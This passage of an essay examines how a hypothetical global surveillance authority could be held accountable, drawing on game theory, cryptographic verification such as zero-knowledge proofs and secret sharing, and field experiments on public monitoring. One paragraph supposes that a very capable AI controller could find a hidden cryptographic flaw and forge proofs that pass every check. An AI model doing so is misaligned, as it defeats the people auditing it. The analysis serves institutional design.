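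His numerical example fits a controller well. Suppose half of all suspicious laboratories are dangerous, and half of the controller's analysts are skilled. Skilled analysts always recognize a dangerous laboratory, but judge a harmless one correctly only half the time. Unskilled analysts are right half the time in both cases. Not even the analysts know who is skilled, and all of them want the public to think they are. If all the analysts follow their evidence, they are right five times out of eight on average.

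If the public learns only whether an analyst was right, she will follow her evidence, because being right improves her reputation. Now suppose the public also sees what she said. If it expects analysts to follow their evidence, these are the chances it will give that she is skilled:

| | The laboratory was dangerous | The laboratory was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| She said "dangerous" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
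| She said "harmless" | 0 | 1/2 |

Saying "dangerous" never makes an analyst look worse and sometimes makes her look much better, so she will say it even when her evidence points to "harmless". The public will realize this and stop learning anything from her answers. Prat shows that in the only equilibria left, analysts ignore their evidence. They are then right only half the time, and nobody can tell which of them are skilled.

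This happens because one answer is much better evidence of skill than the other. In symbols, let a be how much less often skilled analysts raise a false alarm than unskilled ones do, and let b be how much more often they recognize a real danger. When "dangerous" is the more impressive answer and both kinds of laboratory are equally common, showing decisions does no harm if

a/b ≥ (average false-alarm rate) / (average detection rate).

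In the example, the right side is 2/3, but a is zero because skilled and unskilled analysts both raise false alarms half the time. If skilled analysts correctly cleared at least 75 percent of harmless laboratories, showing the public their decisions would do no harm and would help it identify the skilled analysts. So a controller could reduce the problem by training its analysts to recognize harmless work as well as dangerous work.

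A controller succeeds when nothing happens, so few of its results would be visible. If it closes a laboratory, nobody will see what the laboratory would have done. In Prat's model, only the fear of visible failure stops experts from conforming, so showing people decisions becomes less safe as they can see results less often.

A controller could produce some visible results. For example, inspectors could test what was in the freezers of a laboratory it had closed. Rahman's method would help here too, because an outside body could set up a fake laboratory, harmless or apparently dangerous, and publish how the analysts judged it. This would show whether the analysts recognize threats the testers thought of, but not whether they would recognize a new one.

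Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, find that showing results can also make decisions worse when one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other, because it pushes experts toward whichever answer is most likely to be correct. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, an analyst who always says "harmless" will be right 99.9 percent of the time but miss every plot. They find that when one answer is that much more likely beforehand, it is never best to show both decisions and results. A fairer score for a controller's analysts would penalize a missed plot much more than a false alarm.

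Prat advises keeping a decision secret until people can see its consequences. He reports that more than thirty countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. But an analyst might conform even if the record came out five years later, because she might still care about her reputation then. Publishing decisions without names could help, although the head of the controller would still have a reputation to protect.

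The experts in Prat's model also want to look competent, and they cannot rob or persecute anyone. His argument therefore supports some privacy for an analyst's judgment about a laboratory, but not for a search of a dissident's house. American law makes a similar distinction. In the 1974 Watergate ruling, which Prat quotes, the Supreme Court said that advisers who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances", but it still ordered President Nixon to hand over his tapes.

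### Why a right that everyone holds may go unused

If a charter lets everyone inspect the controller's records and report abuses, each person might reasonably expect someone else to do it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) analyzes this kind of situation, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group but has to bear the burden alone.

Let n people notice an abuse. Each gains v if at least one of them reports it, and reporting costs c, which is less than v. If one of them could be certain that the others would stay silent, she would report it herself. When nobody can coordinate and everyone behaves alike, each person reports with some probability, and that probability must leave her indifferent between reporting and waiting. Reporting gives her v − c for certain. Waiting gives her v unless all the others stay silent. So the chance that all n − 1 of the others stay silent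 must equal c/v, and the chance that nobody at all reports is

(c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If reporting costs a tenth of what it is worth to each person, the numbers are:

| People who notice the abuse | Chance that each one reports it | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

With billions of people, the chance that nobody reports is almost exactly c/v, or 10 percent. Once the group is large, adding more people makes almost no difference, but halving c, the burden of reporting, would halve that chance. If c is greater than v, nobody reports, which could easily happen when the victim is a stranger in another country.

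The model probably makes large groups look worse than they are. In a laboratory experiment, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups, but experiments generally haven't confirmed that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. People also differ, and among several billion, some would presumably enjoy reading surveillance records. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, assume that volunteering burdens some people more than others and that each person's burden is private. They find that the average member is never worse off in a larger group, even though the chance of getting a volunteer doesn't always rise.

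Each person may also lose less by reporting when several people do it, because a crowd is harder to punish. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, show that larger groups can then be more likely to act. But they assume that each person's loss shrinks very quickly as more people report. If one person reporting alone would lose a tenth of the report's value, two would lose a hundredth each and three a thousandth each. An organization able to overrule governments could probably punish three people almost as easily as one.

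The simplest remedy is to give one person the job of watching and a duty to report. She can't leave the reporting to others, and the charter could still let everyone else report what she missed. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018) apply the same game to people who punish rule-breakers, and note that a violation can persist because everyone expects someone else to act. The charter should therefore also name the person who has to respond to a report.

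### Bribes and threats

A named watcher is easier to bribe than a crowd. Rahman admits that collusion can defeat his contract, since Ann's scheme fails if somebody tells Bob which nights she took the money. Hurwicz's circle has the same weakness. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, points out that each guard in the circle has some indirect power over her own watcher.

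Strulovici studies a chain of guards in which any two neighbors can make a deal. Suppose a guard would earn 1,000 for exposing the guard before her, who would then pay a penalty of 100,000. Any bribe between those two amounts would leave both better off. To prevent this, the reward has to be at least as large as the penalty. But a reward of 100,000 would tempt her to accuse people without investigating, so she has to face a larger expected penalty for false accusations. Her own watcher then needs a still larger reward, and so on up the chain.

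If rewards have any upper limit, this can't continue. Some guard stops investigating honestly, so the one before her has nothing to fear and stops as well, and so on back to the first guard. Strulovici concludes that when money is limited and neighbors can collude, the answer to Juvenal's question is "no one". The proof assumes that investigations sometimes fail and that guards have no ethical motives, which excludes Hurwicz's intervenors. Whether a controller could have honest guards therefore depends partly on whether it could find people who are honest for ethical reasons.

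Bribery is harder when more people know the secret, although each of them is also more likely to leave reporting to others. In the example above, if each person who knew the secret could collect 1,000 for revealing it, the guilty guard would have to pay each of them at least that much to stay quiet. With more than 100 of them, accepting the penalty would be cheaper than bribing them all. The reward would also give each of them a reason not to wait for the others to report.

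Threats are cheaper than bribes because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, consider an official who can see that an investigation has begun, but not whether anyone complained. If investigations happen only after complaints, he knows somebody complained and can threaten to punish the likely suspect. Fear then keeps everyone quiet, and the investigators can't tell whether silence means the official is honest.

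They propose investigating some officials without a complaint, which makes it harder for an official under investigation to tell whether someone complained. With their illustrative payoffs, the best policy is to investigate 50 percent of officials after a complaint and about 5 percent without one, a ratio of roughly ten to one. If a body investigated every complaint but only 1 percent of other cases, the ratio would be 100 to one, and an investigation would be much stronger evidence that someone had complained. They suggest first making complaints safe enough that people start making them, then increasing both investigation rates in the same proportion.

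*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models courts that add up several accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one unspecified offense. If witnesses fear retaliation and conviction brings a severe penalty, their reports can become almost worthless as evidence. A charter that dismissed the controller's director after enough vague complaints might have this effect, so judging each alleged abuse separately would be safer.

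### A guard who can change the rules

These schemes generally depend on someone who sets the rules and keeps them in place. Ann can promise Bob his wage because Bob can't rewrite the contract. But a controller's officials might be able to abolish the body that tests them, cancel the election or seal the records. In Hurwicz's terms, these are moves in the true game, and the designer of a charter has to account for them.

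Suppose an official could gain 10 from an abuse, but would have a 50 percent chance of facing a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is 50, so she doesn't commit the abuse. But if she could abolish the court at a loss of 5, she would do that first and come out ahead by 5. Raising the penalty to 1,000 wouldn't help, because she would never face it. She is deterred only if she would lose more by abolishing the court than she could gain from the abuse, and for someone who might gain permanent power over the world, almost no loss would be large enough.

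It would be better to make such moves impossible. Hurwicz briefly mentions restraints that need no human guard, such as spikes that slash the tires of drivers who leave a parking lot by the wrong exit. A controller's equivalent might be Bostrom's structured transparency, with a surveillance system that can't run until several independent people enter their keys. Somebody would have to build it before the controller became strong enough to refuse it.

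## Technical systems that can be checked without exposing everything

A controller's founders could build some checks into its equipment before switching it on. Cryptographers and physicists have designed several systems that let outsiders confirm that someone followed a rule without seeing the secrets involved. They include an experiment on metal cubes and a surveillance program that the NSA started and then dropped. None has been used to restrain an institution that could overrule governments.

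### A dog that barks only at bombs

In a 2018 talk, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel described two trade-offs that people usually expect from surveillance. Privacy seems to reduce security, because an officer can't tell whether a bag holds a bomb without opening it. Accountability seems to reduce security too, because people who know how the police choose whom to search can avoid being chosen. A bomb-sniffing dog eases both problems. The officer opens only the bags that make the dog bark, and the owner can hear whether it barked. But bombs are so rare that most barks could be false alarms unless the dog is very accurate.

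Garfinkel thinks software could be easier to hold to account than officers, because auditors can examine one program instead of thousands of people and can measure its error rate. He also mentions a method for finding tax fraud by comparing companies' records without collecting them, and believes the Estonian government has used it.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, give the general idea a definition. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with the knowledge. They divide this into five parts and illustrate each with a letter. The last column applies the parts to a controller:

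| Part | In a letter | In a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | An envelope hides the contents from the postal service | Software searches people's data, but the staff can't read the data |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out sensitive details | Nobody can work out from the published totals whom the controller searched |
| Input verification | A signature shows who wrote it | Sensors sign their recordings, so officials can't substitute fakes |
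| Output verification | A wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it | An auditor confirms that the software applied the approved rules |
| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Several outside bodies must agree before anyone changes who can see what |

Trask and colleagues call the question of who watches the watchers the "recursive oversight problem". An auditor normally has to see sensitive data to check how someone else used it, and can then misuse it too. Cryptography can let her run an agreed test on data she can't read. A controller could then have many auditors without giving any of them sensitive data they could leak.

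The NSA's ThinThread program had a safeguard of this kind. According to Peterson and colleagues, who rely on a 2015 article, the program was started by a senior official, William Binney, and it filtered communications and automatically encrypted data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with a serious crime. The program ended just before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it. This second-hand account gives no figures on how well ThinThread worked. If the account is accurate, the safeguard failed because the NSA was free to drop it.

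### Finding one phone among 150,000

A safeguard is harder to remove if several institutions hold the keys. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) starts from an "openness principle", which requires any process that uses private data about people who aren't targets to be public and unclassified. Secret processes may use only public information, or private information about targets that officials obtained with a warrant through an open process. A controller could therefore keep an investigation secret, but would have to make its search methods public.

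Their main example is a series of bank robberies. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near three banks during the robberies. Only one phone had been at all three, and its owner was one of the robbers. But the FBI had also collected the numbers of about 150,000 other people, and the authors don't know whether it kept them.

Their protocol finds the one phone without revealing the others:

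1. A repository stores the phone numbers, each locked with the keys of several agencies. The locks are randomized, so two copies of the same number look different.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own lock and adds a new one with a temporary key. It can't read the numbers, because the other agencies' locks are still on.
3. The new locks aren't randomized. Once every agency has had its turn, two copies of the same number look the same, so the agencies can see which scrambled numbers appear in all three sets.
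4. If there are far too many matches, any agency can delete its temporary key, and nobody can read them. Otherwise the agencies unlock the matches and nothing else.

With three servers, this took 10.5 minutes for 150,000 entries. If the time grew in proportion to the number of entries, the same servers would need more than a year for 8 billion, but a thousand times as much hardware could finish in about nine hours. That hardware would cost little compared with Bostrom's freedom tags.

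A second protocol traces a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, a search three steps out from one suspect takes in about 27,000 people. The agencies receive these people's phone numbers only in encrypted form, and can then look for matches with another list. The warrant sets the number of steps and stops the search from continuing through any phone with too many contacts, since otherwise everyone who had called the same pizza place would be linked. In a test on data from 1.6 million users of a Slovak social network, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted entries took less than two minutes. The phone companies learn which of their customers the search took in, so they could tell if the agencies later understated its size.

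Segal and colleagues assume that everyone follows the steps and that the agencies don't all collude. They chose three agencies to correspond to three branches of government. If three departments of a controller held the keys instead, they would all answer to the same director, so at least one key would have to belong to someone the director couldn't dismiss. The method also works only when investigators know which lists to compare. It could find anyone who had bought three particular rare ingredients, but not a plotter whose purchases looked ordinary.

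### Checking a warhead without looking inside

These protocols limit what agencies learn, but the public still has to trust that the agencies followed the warrant. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could reduce the need for that trust.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two small bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him the number.

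1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts them to make sure that they match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals are equal, he accepts that the bags were too.

Suppose each bag holds 40 marbles and each of the last two buckets already held 7,316. After the bags are emptied into the buckets, Bob counts 7,356 marbles in each. He learns almost nothing about how many were in the bags, because he doesn't know how many the buckets held before. If the bags held 40 and 37, Alice would need a rigged pair of buckets to hide the difference, and Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten.

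Disarmament inspectors have a similar problem. They want to confirm that a warhead is real before it is dismantled, but its owner won't reveal the design. Glaser, Barak and Goldston calculated in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) that a zero-knowledge test could detect missing material without revealing anything about the warhead.

The owner first secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's neutron image. A beam of neutrons then passes through the warhead under inspection and adds that warhead's image to the negative. If the warhead matches the genuine one, the image and the negative cancel out, and the detectors show the same count everywhere, as if nothing had been in the beam. If it is a fake, some of its features appear in the counts.

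An owner could cheat by preparing a negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which detectors to use on the genuine warhead and which to use on the one being checked. A cheating owner has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, but only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after the first round and 95 percent after the fifth.

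In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method on two-inch cubes of aluminum and steel hidden under a hood. With seven detectors, they could confirm that an arrangement of cubes matched the original and could recognize arrangements that differed significantly. Real warheads would be harder to verify, partly because two of the same type may not be exactly alike. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) tests another version in computer simulations and leaves the effect of such differences for later research.

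The test can show only that two objects match, so the inspectors need one warhead they already know is genuine. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking it from a deployed missile or other delivery system that the inspectors choose. Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories (2015) pointed out that inspectors would also have to keep track of it between inspections.

A controller's sensors could go through a similar test. A few inspectors with clearances would take one apart to confirm that it detected radiation and couldn't record faces. Inspectors without clearances could then check that the sealed sensors in the streets matched it. But if the first group missed a hidden microphone, every sensor with the same microphone would pass.

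### Proofs about secret court orders

Zero-knowledge proofs work better on digital records than on warheads, because two copies of a file can be exactly alike. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a record-keeping system in which an agency can prove that its records obey certain rules while hiding both the records and the rules. The agency also couldn't backdate the records. The system would help a court that knew the rules and wanted to reassure the public. It would do little for ordinary people, who would know that officials were obeying some rule but not how to obey it themselves.

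Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed and timed a system for American courts. Judges often seal the orders that let police demand someone's data from a technology company. Judge Stephen Smith, whose criticisms inspired the design, says that courts forget many of these orders, so that a temporary seal becomes permanent. The proposed remedy is a public ledger that nobody can edit:

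1. A judge who signs an order posts a "commitment" to it, along with the date when the seal expires. The commitment is a string of characters that reveals nothing about the order but that she can later show belongs to that order and no other.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send the company. They add a zero-knowledge proof that it names the same account as the judge's order.
3. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied and a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.
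4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to publish the order, and can check it against her commitment.

MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* calls the commitment an "iron-clad promise" to publish later. That is a little too strong, because a judge could still refuse to release the order, but people would know it existed and could ask for it.

The ledger would make some abuses much harder. In 2016, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. A company that checked the ledger would have found no commitment from a judge that matched the forged orders.

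Courts could also publish totals without revealing each judge's figure. A judge who had issued 14 orders would split that number into twelve random-looking pieces and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. Any eleven of the pieces reveal nothing about the number, but the twelve courts can work together to calculate the total for all judges without seeing any individual figure.

Frankle and colleagues measured these times:

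| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Making a proof | a few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking a simple proof | a few milliseconds |
| Checking a proof that hides which of 1,000 orders it refers to | about a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | under 20 seconds |

The tests all ran on a single type of 16-core computer and used randomly generated figures for the totals, so a real network of courts would be slower. But the existing paperwork takes hours or days, and a two-minute delay would hardly matter even to a controller in a hurry.

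The ledger could still reveal an investigation, however. In a quiet district, a new commitment from the local judge might warn a gang that someone was watching it. To reduce this risk, the proofs can refer to one order among 1,000, and a judge can sign on behalf of a larger group of courts. A controller might also post the same number of commitments every day, adding blank ones when needed, and publish the real totals later.

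### Agreements about AI

Garfinkel suggests using such methods to verify arms agreements, since inspections can expose weapons designs or commercial secrets. Agreements about AI would have the same problem. Suppose a treaty capped the computing power used to train any model. Companies could post commitments to logs of what their chips had done. Inspectors would choose parts of the logs at random, rerun those computations in a secure building, and publish only whether the results matched. If 1 percent of the log entries were false, rerunning 300 randomly chosen entries would catch at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

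A company that trained the forbidden model in an unlisted data center would pass this test. Inspectors would therefore also have to count the chips, much as nuclear inspectors track uranium.

Another problem is finding out who is responsible for an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that splits the identifying records between two agencies. The State Information Center knows which agents belong to a reference number but not whose number it is. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents that person runs. Businesses can confirm that a real person or company stands behind an agent without learning who. To trace an agent, a legal authority has to get the reference number from the center and then the name from the ministry.

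The authors call this "split-knowledge binding". They admit that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. They argue that the split at least leaves a record at two agencies. Some of them work for bodies that run the system. They report no results from public use because they wrote before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026.

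He and colleagues also say that such a system makes most sense when private companies are a greater threat to people than the state is. They advise against deploying it if nobody can show that courts restrain the authority doing the tracing. A global controller would probably fail that test, unless its founders had created a court that it couldn't overrule.

### How many keys to require

Cryptography can do better than two agencies that answer to the same state. In secret sharing, a computer splits a key among several trustees so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. If two trustees are enough, the key could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, with each trustee holding one point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and find the key, but one alone can't rule out any height, because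 lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Requiring five trustees takes a more complicated curve that four points can't determine.

Suppose a controller has seven trustees and can't decrypt anyone's data without enough of them. Each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and, separately, a 10 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency:

| Trustees needed | Chance that enough are corrupt to misuse the system | Chance that too few are available in an emergency |
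|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% |

Requiring three trustees instead of five swaps the two risks. The right number depends on whether misuse or delay would be worse, which mathematics can't settle. Five corrupt trustees could misuse the system for years, whereas the 2.6 percent chance of finding too few trustees applies to each emergency separately. Over 27 emergencies, the chance of at least one such failure would be about even. A failure might not matter if the controller could try again the next morning, but it would if a plotter was about to release a pathogen.

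These figures are probably too optimistic about corruption. People would try hard to bribe or threaten trustees who held a key to the whole world's data. If that raised each trustee's chance of corruption to 30 percent, at least five of the seven would be corrupt 2.9 percent of the time. The trustees might also fail together. If there were a 1 percent chance that one government secretly controlled all of them, the risk of misuse would rise from about 0.02 percent to just over 1 percent, and adding more trustees whom the same government could control wouldn't reduce it. Choosing trustees from rival countries would help more, although rivals might refuse to cooperate even in a real emergency. If each trustee were absent or obstructive 20 percent of the time, requiring five of them to approve would block the controller about 15 percent of the time.

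A charter could require different numbers of trustees for different acts, perhaps five of the seven to open someone's data but only three to shut a search down. Letting any single trustee shut it down would be riskier, because there is a 52 percent chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt.

### What a valid proof leaves out

A controller could pass all of these checks and still abuse people, because its officials might keep some searches off the ledger. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't make the log match what happened. In their design, the police and the company have reason to report each other's false entries, but if they colluded, they could post nothing at all. The design then relies on a judge to ask for the missing entries when prosecutors bring the data to court. A controller that raided laboratories without prosecuting anyone would avoid this check,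 because the data would never reach court.

Trustees could help check the ledger if nobody could open a feed without their keys. They would have their own count of how many feeds officials had opened, and anyone could compare it with the ledger. Both counts would miss any feeds that officials could open without those keys, such as feeds from a second set of cameras that nobody had told the trustees about.

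The rules may also be bad. A proof could show that every search matched a judge's order, even if every order targeted dissidents. Trask and colleagues warn that their tools are "morally agnostic", and that someone should always ask who a flow of information is ideal for. Search totals can reveal some bad rules, for example if a third of all searches are in a country with 1 percent of the world's people. But people would still have to decide whether that country had more dangerous laboratories or merely an unpopular government.

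A failed proof also carries no automatic penalty. Frankle and colleagues leave punishment to the legal system, which might have little power over a controller. The trustees could withhold their keys until the controller explained the failure, though officials would presumably say the delay was putting humanity at risk.

### Who can check the mathematics

Anyone with an ordinary computer could probably check one of Frankle's proofs in a second or so. But most people would have to download a program and couldn't tell whether it really checked the proof. A controller could circulate one that accepted every proof. In practice, the public would rely on a few thousand specialists, or perhaps fewer.

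The public would still be better placed than in the hydrogen bomb case, where critics needed clearances to see the evidence. A cryptographer in Lagos could check the proofs just as well as one on the controller's payroll, and if they disagreed, others could rerun the check. Universities in rival countries could write separate programs to check the proofs. Somebody should also pay them to keep checking, because otherwise each might assume that the others were doing it.

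Physical tests may be easier for nonspecialists to follow than proofs. Philippe and colleagues used detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. The detectors had no electronics, so there was no circuit for the owner to tamper with or the inspector to use for spying. A nonspecialist could count the bubbles but would need a physicist to explain what the count meant.

Even the specialists could be wrong about the mathematics. The court system's proofs can hide secret information from someone with unlimited computing power, but they are guaranteed to protect against false statements only if the cheater has limited computing power. Anyone who knew the random numbers used to create the system's proving keys could also forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues would therefore have several institutions create the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest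 and destroys its share of the random numbers.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 show that widely trusted cryptography can have undiscovered flaws. If the controller were a very capable AI, it might find such a flaw first and could then produce false proofs that pass every check. Requiring each proof in two forms, based on different mathematics, would make this harder.

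## Field experiments and surveys on public monitoring

Proof that an official broke a rule is useful only if somebody reads it and acts. Economists and political scientists have tested whether ordinary people do this when they get the chance. In most of their studies, they randomly chose which villages, clinics or police officers would get extra scrutiny, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the scrutiny. The officials had far less power than a global authority would, but they faced some of the same temptations.

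### Digging up roads in Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), a study of theft from road projects in 608 Indonesian villages, comes closest to a direct comparison of expert and public monitoring. Each village was about to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically using about $8,800 of government money. A local team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at public meetings. Officials could steal by billing for gravel that never arrived, or for the wages of people who had worked for free.

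In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors were certain to inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent, and would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. In a separate lottery, about a third of the 608 villages each received several hundred written invitations to the spending meetings, and another third received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head normally decides whom to invite.

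To find out how much money was missing, engineers dug ten holes in each road and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken even built four short test roads to see how much sand and gravel disappears when nobody steals any. He then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent:

| What the village received | Spending missing without it | Spending missing with it |
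|---|---|---|
| A certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

The audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Most versions of the analysis support this, but one gives a reduction of only 4.8 points for the roads alone, which could be due to chance. The two smaller reductions could easily be due to chance too. The invitations did raise attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or some 40 percent, and made discussion of corruption more likely. But such discussions were so rare that the increase amounted to fewer than three per hundred meetings.

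Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken thinks a 25 or 50 percent chance of an audit might have achieved most of the benefit, though he didn't test this. If he is right, a controller's auditors could examine a sample of its decisions and still deter much of the abuse.

### Why the villagers found so little

The invitations did reduce missing wages, from about 37 percent to 18 percent, but they hardly changed missing materials, and materials made up most of the budget. A worker who had gone unpaid could come to the meeting and demand his money. A thicker layer of gravel would benefit everyone who used the road, so each villager could leave the complaining to someone else, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The invitations reduced missing wages less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend.

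If a controller wrongly watched people, they would, like the unpaid workers, have a personal reason to complain and some knowledge of the facts. But unlike the workers, they might not know they had been watched unless the controller had to tell them afterwards.

The effect of the comment forms also depended on who handed them out. About 18 percent of the spending was missing where schools sent the forms home with children, 28 percent where neighborhood heads distributed them, and 25 percent in villages that got neither invitations nor forms. The result for schools has borderline statistical significance, but the comments support it. Comments collected through neighborhood heads were more favorable even though more money was missing in those villages, so the heads had probably given the forms to their friends. Bostrom's panels of random citizens would have the same weakness if the controller's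 staff drew the names.

### Why the audits worked

The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of the villages they visited, but it was usually a missing receipt or an improperly chosen supplier, and they almost never had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Even so, the prospect of an audit seems to have been enough to deter wrongdoing. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, when the engineers had already measured the roads.

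Officials had more to fear from their neighbors than from the courts. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6 percent in villages where the head would face an election within two years. The public was therefore useful for judging what the experts had found, though it was poor at investigating. But the heads' election dates were not randomly assigned. Every audited village also had both a visit and a public reading of the findings, so we can't tell from this study how well secret audits would have worked.

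Officials may also have profited by steering jobs to relatives, since the auditors did not check who was hired. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely, compared with an average household's chance of 30 percent. The officials may instead have been trying to hire reliable people. If a controller's auditors likewise counted only the feeds that its officers opened, an officer with a grudge might ask a friend in a national police force to do the spying.

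Time could weaken the audits too. Auditors who keep returning to the same villages may become easier to bribe, so Olken suggests rotating them.

### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

People have a more personal interest in a clinic than in the thickness of a road. In a trial that began in 2004, Björkman and Svensson tested whether villagers in Uganda could improve their local clinics (*Power to the People*, 2009). They chose half of 50 rural clinics at random. Local organizations gave villagers report cards on those clinics' performance and helped villagers and staff agree on a plan for improving them.

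After a year, 26 percent fewer children under five were dying around these clinics than around the others, and the clinics were treating 20 percent more outpatients. These figures come from a later paper on the same clinics, *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017), which found that most of the gains remained more than four years after the program began, when child deaths were 23 percent lower.

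The researchers also tested a cheaper program, with the meetings and plans but no report cards, in a trial of 25 other clinics, 13 in the program and 12 outside it. After two years, it had not improved care or health. The villagers there mostly asked for things that neither they nor the staff could provide, such as more government money, while villagers with report cards talked about absent staff, opening hours and long waits. The trial was small, and the researchers had not designed it for a direct comparison with the first. Still, it suggests that a controller should publish both its raw records and figures people can act on, such as how often each office opens feeds without good reason.

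Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018) reanalyzed the original data in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*. They confirmed that the program had changed health workers' behavior and how much people used the clinics, but they had reservations about some of the other results.

### The larger trial

A much larger trial tested nearly the same program ten years later. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, studied 187 Ugandan clinics and 7,288 households. The program again included report cards, meetings and joint plans, and the organizers came back every six months to check on progress.

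Twenty months later, villagers were not watching their health workers any more closely than before. They didn't use the clinics more, and child deaths had not fallen. Care improved a little. For example, the clinics ran out of important drugs less often. The overall improvement in care was 0.07 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect. Since the villagers had not put more pressure on the staff, the staff were probably responding to the program itself.

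Low attendance doesn't explain the difference between the trials very well. Only about 100 people came to the average meeting, and fewer than a fifth of households had heard of the meetings, but the first trial had also reached only a small minority. Raffler and colleagues think the villagers couldn't tell whether a clinic was bad because the nurses were lazy or because the government hadn't sent any drugs, and had no way to punish a lazy nurse anyway. The public watching a controller could have both problems. If an attack succeeded, officials could blame a government's refusal to share data, and few outsiders could tell whether they were right.

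Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen, from 117 deaths before the age of five per 1,000 children when the first trial began to 59 by the second. In the areas where any children had died in the period before the second trial, the program did reduce child deaths. The researchers also compared six similar trials from several countries and found that clinic use rose only in the three places with the highest child mortality. In those places, simply getting sick people to a clinic may have helped. Citizen pressure increased in only one of the five trials that measured it, the first Ugandan trial.

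Local health officials, who could discipline the staff, attended some of the meetings in the larger trial. Care improved nearly twice as much where they attended. Their attendance was not randomized, and they may have gone to places that were already improving, so this may not be further evidence for watchers with authority.

### Telling voters about politicians

Voters can dismiss a politician, a power villagers don't have over a nurse. Raffler and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch, in which Ugandan politicians performed better after voters received information about their work, but only in competitive constituencies. In the Metaketa trials, which Thad Dunning and colleagues published together in 2019, researchers in several countries told people before an election how their politicians had performed. On average, this made little difference to how people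 voted.

If a charter let the public vote on a controller's director, publishing the director's record might achieve little unless a rival had a realistic chance of winning. Ensuring that would be hard if the director could spy on the rival.

### What people believed they could see and change

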